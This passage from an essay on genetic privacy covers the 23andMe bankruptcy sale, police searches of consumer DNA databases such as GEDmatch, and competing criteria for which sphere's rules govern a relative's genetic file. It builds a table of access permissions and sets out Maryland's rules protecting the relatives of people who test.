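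Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025) objected that Richards had not considered whether a buyer that took over 23andMe's promises along with its data would be breaking any of them. It also saw no reason to treat a bankruptcy differently from a merger, since the company could have sold itself a year earlier without any of these proceedings. This is a fair criticism of the focus on bankruptcy, but customers who would mind a bankruptcy sale might mind a merger just as much, and the comparison could equally support asking for consent in both.

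On 27 June Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale of 23andMe to TTAM for $305 million. Walsh wrote that the deal "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense". TTAM kept customers' existing rights to delete their data and to withdraw from research. The old company, now called Chrome Holding, still faced claims over a 2023 data breach. *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a settlement in October that still needs the bankruptcy court's approval.

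The sale might have affected police access more than it did. No general law stops a testing company from opening its database to the police, so access depends largely on the owner's choice. Richards recommended that the buyer actively contest police requests for data. Verogen, which makes DNA sequencing products for forensic laboratories, had already bought GEDmatch in December 2019.

### What puts a record in a sphere

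If the driver's cousin's file belongs to a sphere, its sphere could depend on what the file contains, who holds it, why the cousin gave his DNA, or what the person requesting it wants to do with it. These criteria point to different spheres. The contents suggest medicine, and the holder suggests commerce. The cousin took the test to learn about his family, which suggests kinship, a separate sphere in Walzer's account. A detective's intended use would put the file in criminal justice, while a researcher's would put it in medicine.

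The content of genetic data is an unreliable guide to which field's rules should apply, because it depends on what people can currently read from the data. In October 2018 a study in *Cell* showed that investigators could link police profiles, which many had thought medically meaningless, to the detailed files that consumer companies produce. Scientific American quotes the law professor Erin Murphy as saying that the *Cell* study and Erlich's both showed "how deeply you can reach into a family and a population". If content decided which rules applied, a laboratory discovery could reclassify millions of police records as medical data.

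Using the holder to decide which sphere data belongs to has a similar result. Under that rule, when Verogen bought GEDmatch, a million people's family research would have moved from a hobby site into the forensic industry without any of them doing anything. The rule also equates spheres with industries, which Nissenbaum rejected.

The purpose of collection is more stable, since it stays the same whoever buys the company. The principle of purpose limitation already relies on it. But people take these tests for several reasons at once, including health, and since 2018 some have uploaded their results specifically to help the police. The company can also describe the purpose so broadly that it covers almost anything.

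The intended use of a record can't by itself determine which sphere the record belongs to. If it did, no record could ever be in the wrong sphere, and the bank could treat the driver's blood test as commercial because it wanted to make a loan. Van den Hoven comes close to this position when he writes that data have no meaning separate from the context in which they are used. But his examples of informational injustice depend on the opposite assumption, because a library user can object to a librarian's use of his cholesterol level only if the figure still belongs to medicine after it reaches the library.

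Van den Hoven criticised Nissenbaum for not explaining where contexts end, and conceded that without such an explanation the idea of separate spheres is "practically empty". With Vincent Wiegel and Gert-Jan Lokhorst, he developed a remedy that replaces the boundary with a list of statements about which actions people may, must or must not perform on the data. In a hospital, for instance, a janitor may not print patients' records and a nurse may not change laboratory results. Software designers can turn such a list into a table of permissions without anyone having to settle what medical privacy is in general.

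### A table of permissions for the cousin's file

The table below applies the idea to the cousin's file. It assumes a contract that allows only the matching of customers with each other, the sale of the company, and, if the customer opts in, research and police searches. Under the content criterion, only health care and medical research justify access. The holder criterion permits exactly what the contract allows. The purpose criterion permits whatever helps customers trace their families, and the use criterion applies the ordinary rule of the recipient's sphere.

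| Recipient and action | Content | Holder | Purpose of collection | Use sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer looks for cousins | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A university studies inherited disease | Yes | If he opted in | No | Yes |
| A detective looks for a killer's relatives | No | If he opted in | No | Yes, for a serious crime |
| A detective reads his disease risks | No | No | No | If it helps the investigation |
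| A life insurer reads his disease risks | No | No | No | If he agrees in return for cover |
| A new owner takes over the database | For health purposes only | Yes | If it keeps the service running | Depends on its plans |

In the row for other customers, only the content criterion rules out access, which counts heavily against it because it would close a genealogy site to genealogists. In the rows about disease risks, every criterion except the use sought flatly rules out access, although these uses are the most likely to harm him. The criteria conflict most over the detective's search for a killer's relatives. The content and the purpose of collection rule it out, the seriousness of the crime supports it, and under the contract the customer decides.

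The common default is based on the purpose of collection, so the answers in that column apply until the customer consents or a legislature authorizes something else. Maryland's legislature authorized the detective's search and combined several criteria in doing so. It took the seriousness of the crime from criminal law and the need for users' consent from the relationship between a site and its customers. Its ban on looking for disease risks treats the contents of the DNA data as medical information. The statute doesn't assign DNA to one sphere, so legislators who disagreed about where it belonged could still have voted for each rule.

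This is the main advantage of van den Hoven's remedy, but it raises a problem for the theory of spheres. A table shows where people have drawn a boundary but not why. Van den Hoven accepts that somebody has to argue for each permission, and in Maryland's case the arguments could be about harm, consent and the gravity of murder, none of which depends on the idea of spheres. Spheres may still help by suggesting which rows the table should include. Someone who thinks of DNA only as a commercial product might not think to ban detectives from looking for psychological traits.

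Access permissions based on role work better in hospitals than on genealogy websites. A hospital knows which of its employees are nurses and which are janitors, but GEDmatch in 2018 could not tell detectives from customers. The detectives looking for the Golden State Killer used the site as ordinary users, so a rule allowing users to search for relatives would have allowed their search. Permissions by role work only if someone checks the roles or a law punishes people who misstate them.

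### Relatives who never took a test

Every entry in the table depends on the cousin or the recipient. The driver appears in none of them. She never took a test, but she shares about an eighth of her DNA with the cousin if they are first cousins. Closer relatives' DNA reveals more. In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) predicted people's DNA from a sibling's with 91.9 per cent accuracy at positions where the sibling has two copies of the common variant. This accuracy is partly because the variants are common in everyone, but they also found that a small number of matching positions is enough to confirm that two people are siblings.

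European law defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Van den Hoven thinks this leads people to protect a description only when they already have someone in mind. But detectives often open a file on an unknown person, such as "the murderer of Kennedy", and add facts until the description fits one person. A genetic match to a cousin of whoever left the blood helps them do this. Van den Hoven would therefore protect "identity relevant information", which would include much of what one person's DNA shows about the rest of the family.

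Consent can't protect the relatives of people who upload their DNA. If every relative had a veto, a person with several hundred third cousins could never upload anything. If no relative has one, a single cousin can decide for the whole family. A contract doesn't protect them either, because they haven't signed one. The third-party doctrine doesn't quite apply to them, since they gave the company nothing, but a court might still find that they have no claim to someone else's file.

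A police search of a consumer genetic database affects people with different interests. The killer's wish to stay hidden deserves little weight. But his brother may be a suspect for a few weeks because he is the right age, and an innocent woman may learn from a detective that her father was not her biological father. These harms are usually much smaller than the harm of an unsolved murder, which is a reason to allow searches for murder but perhaps not for shoplifting.

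The public seems to care a lot about the privacy of customers' relatives. Tjader and colleagues asked 1,123 American adults to choose between hypothetical police programmes that differed in six respects. Privacy for relatives who were not customers had the most influence on their choices, at 33 per cent, just ahead of the number of additional cases solved, at 31 per cent. Respondents disliked programmes that collected relatives' DNA secretly, and accepted collection under a warrant almost as readily as voluntary collection. Customers' own privacy accounted for about 1 per cent, but the programmes differed only in how much the police would see about customers, not in whether customers had agreed to police searches. When asked directly, 79 per cent of respondents wanted policies to protect customers' privacy.

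In most of the United States, the police can still secretly test DNA from a relative's rubbish without a warrant. Maryland requires them to get the relative's written consent first, to record the consent conversation on video or audio, and to explain that the relative is not a suspect and may refuse. They can collect a sample secretly only after satisfying a court that asking would risk the suspect's escape, the loss of evidence or similar damage to the investigation. Fear that a relative will refuse is not enough, and once someone has refused, the police may not collect that person's DNA secretly. But if a sibling of that person agrees to give a sample, the genealogists can learn nearly as much from it.
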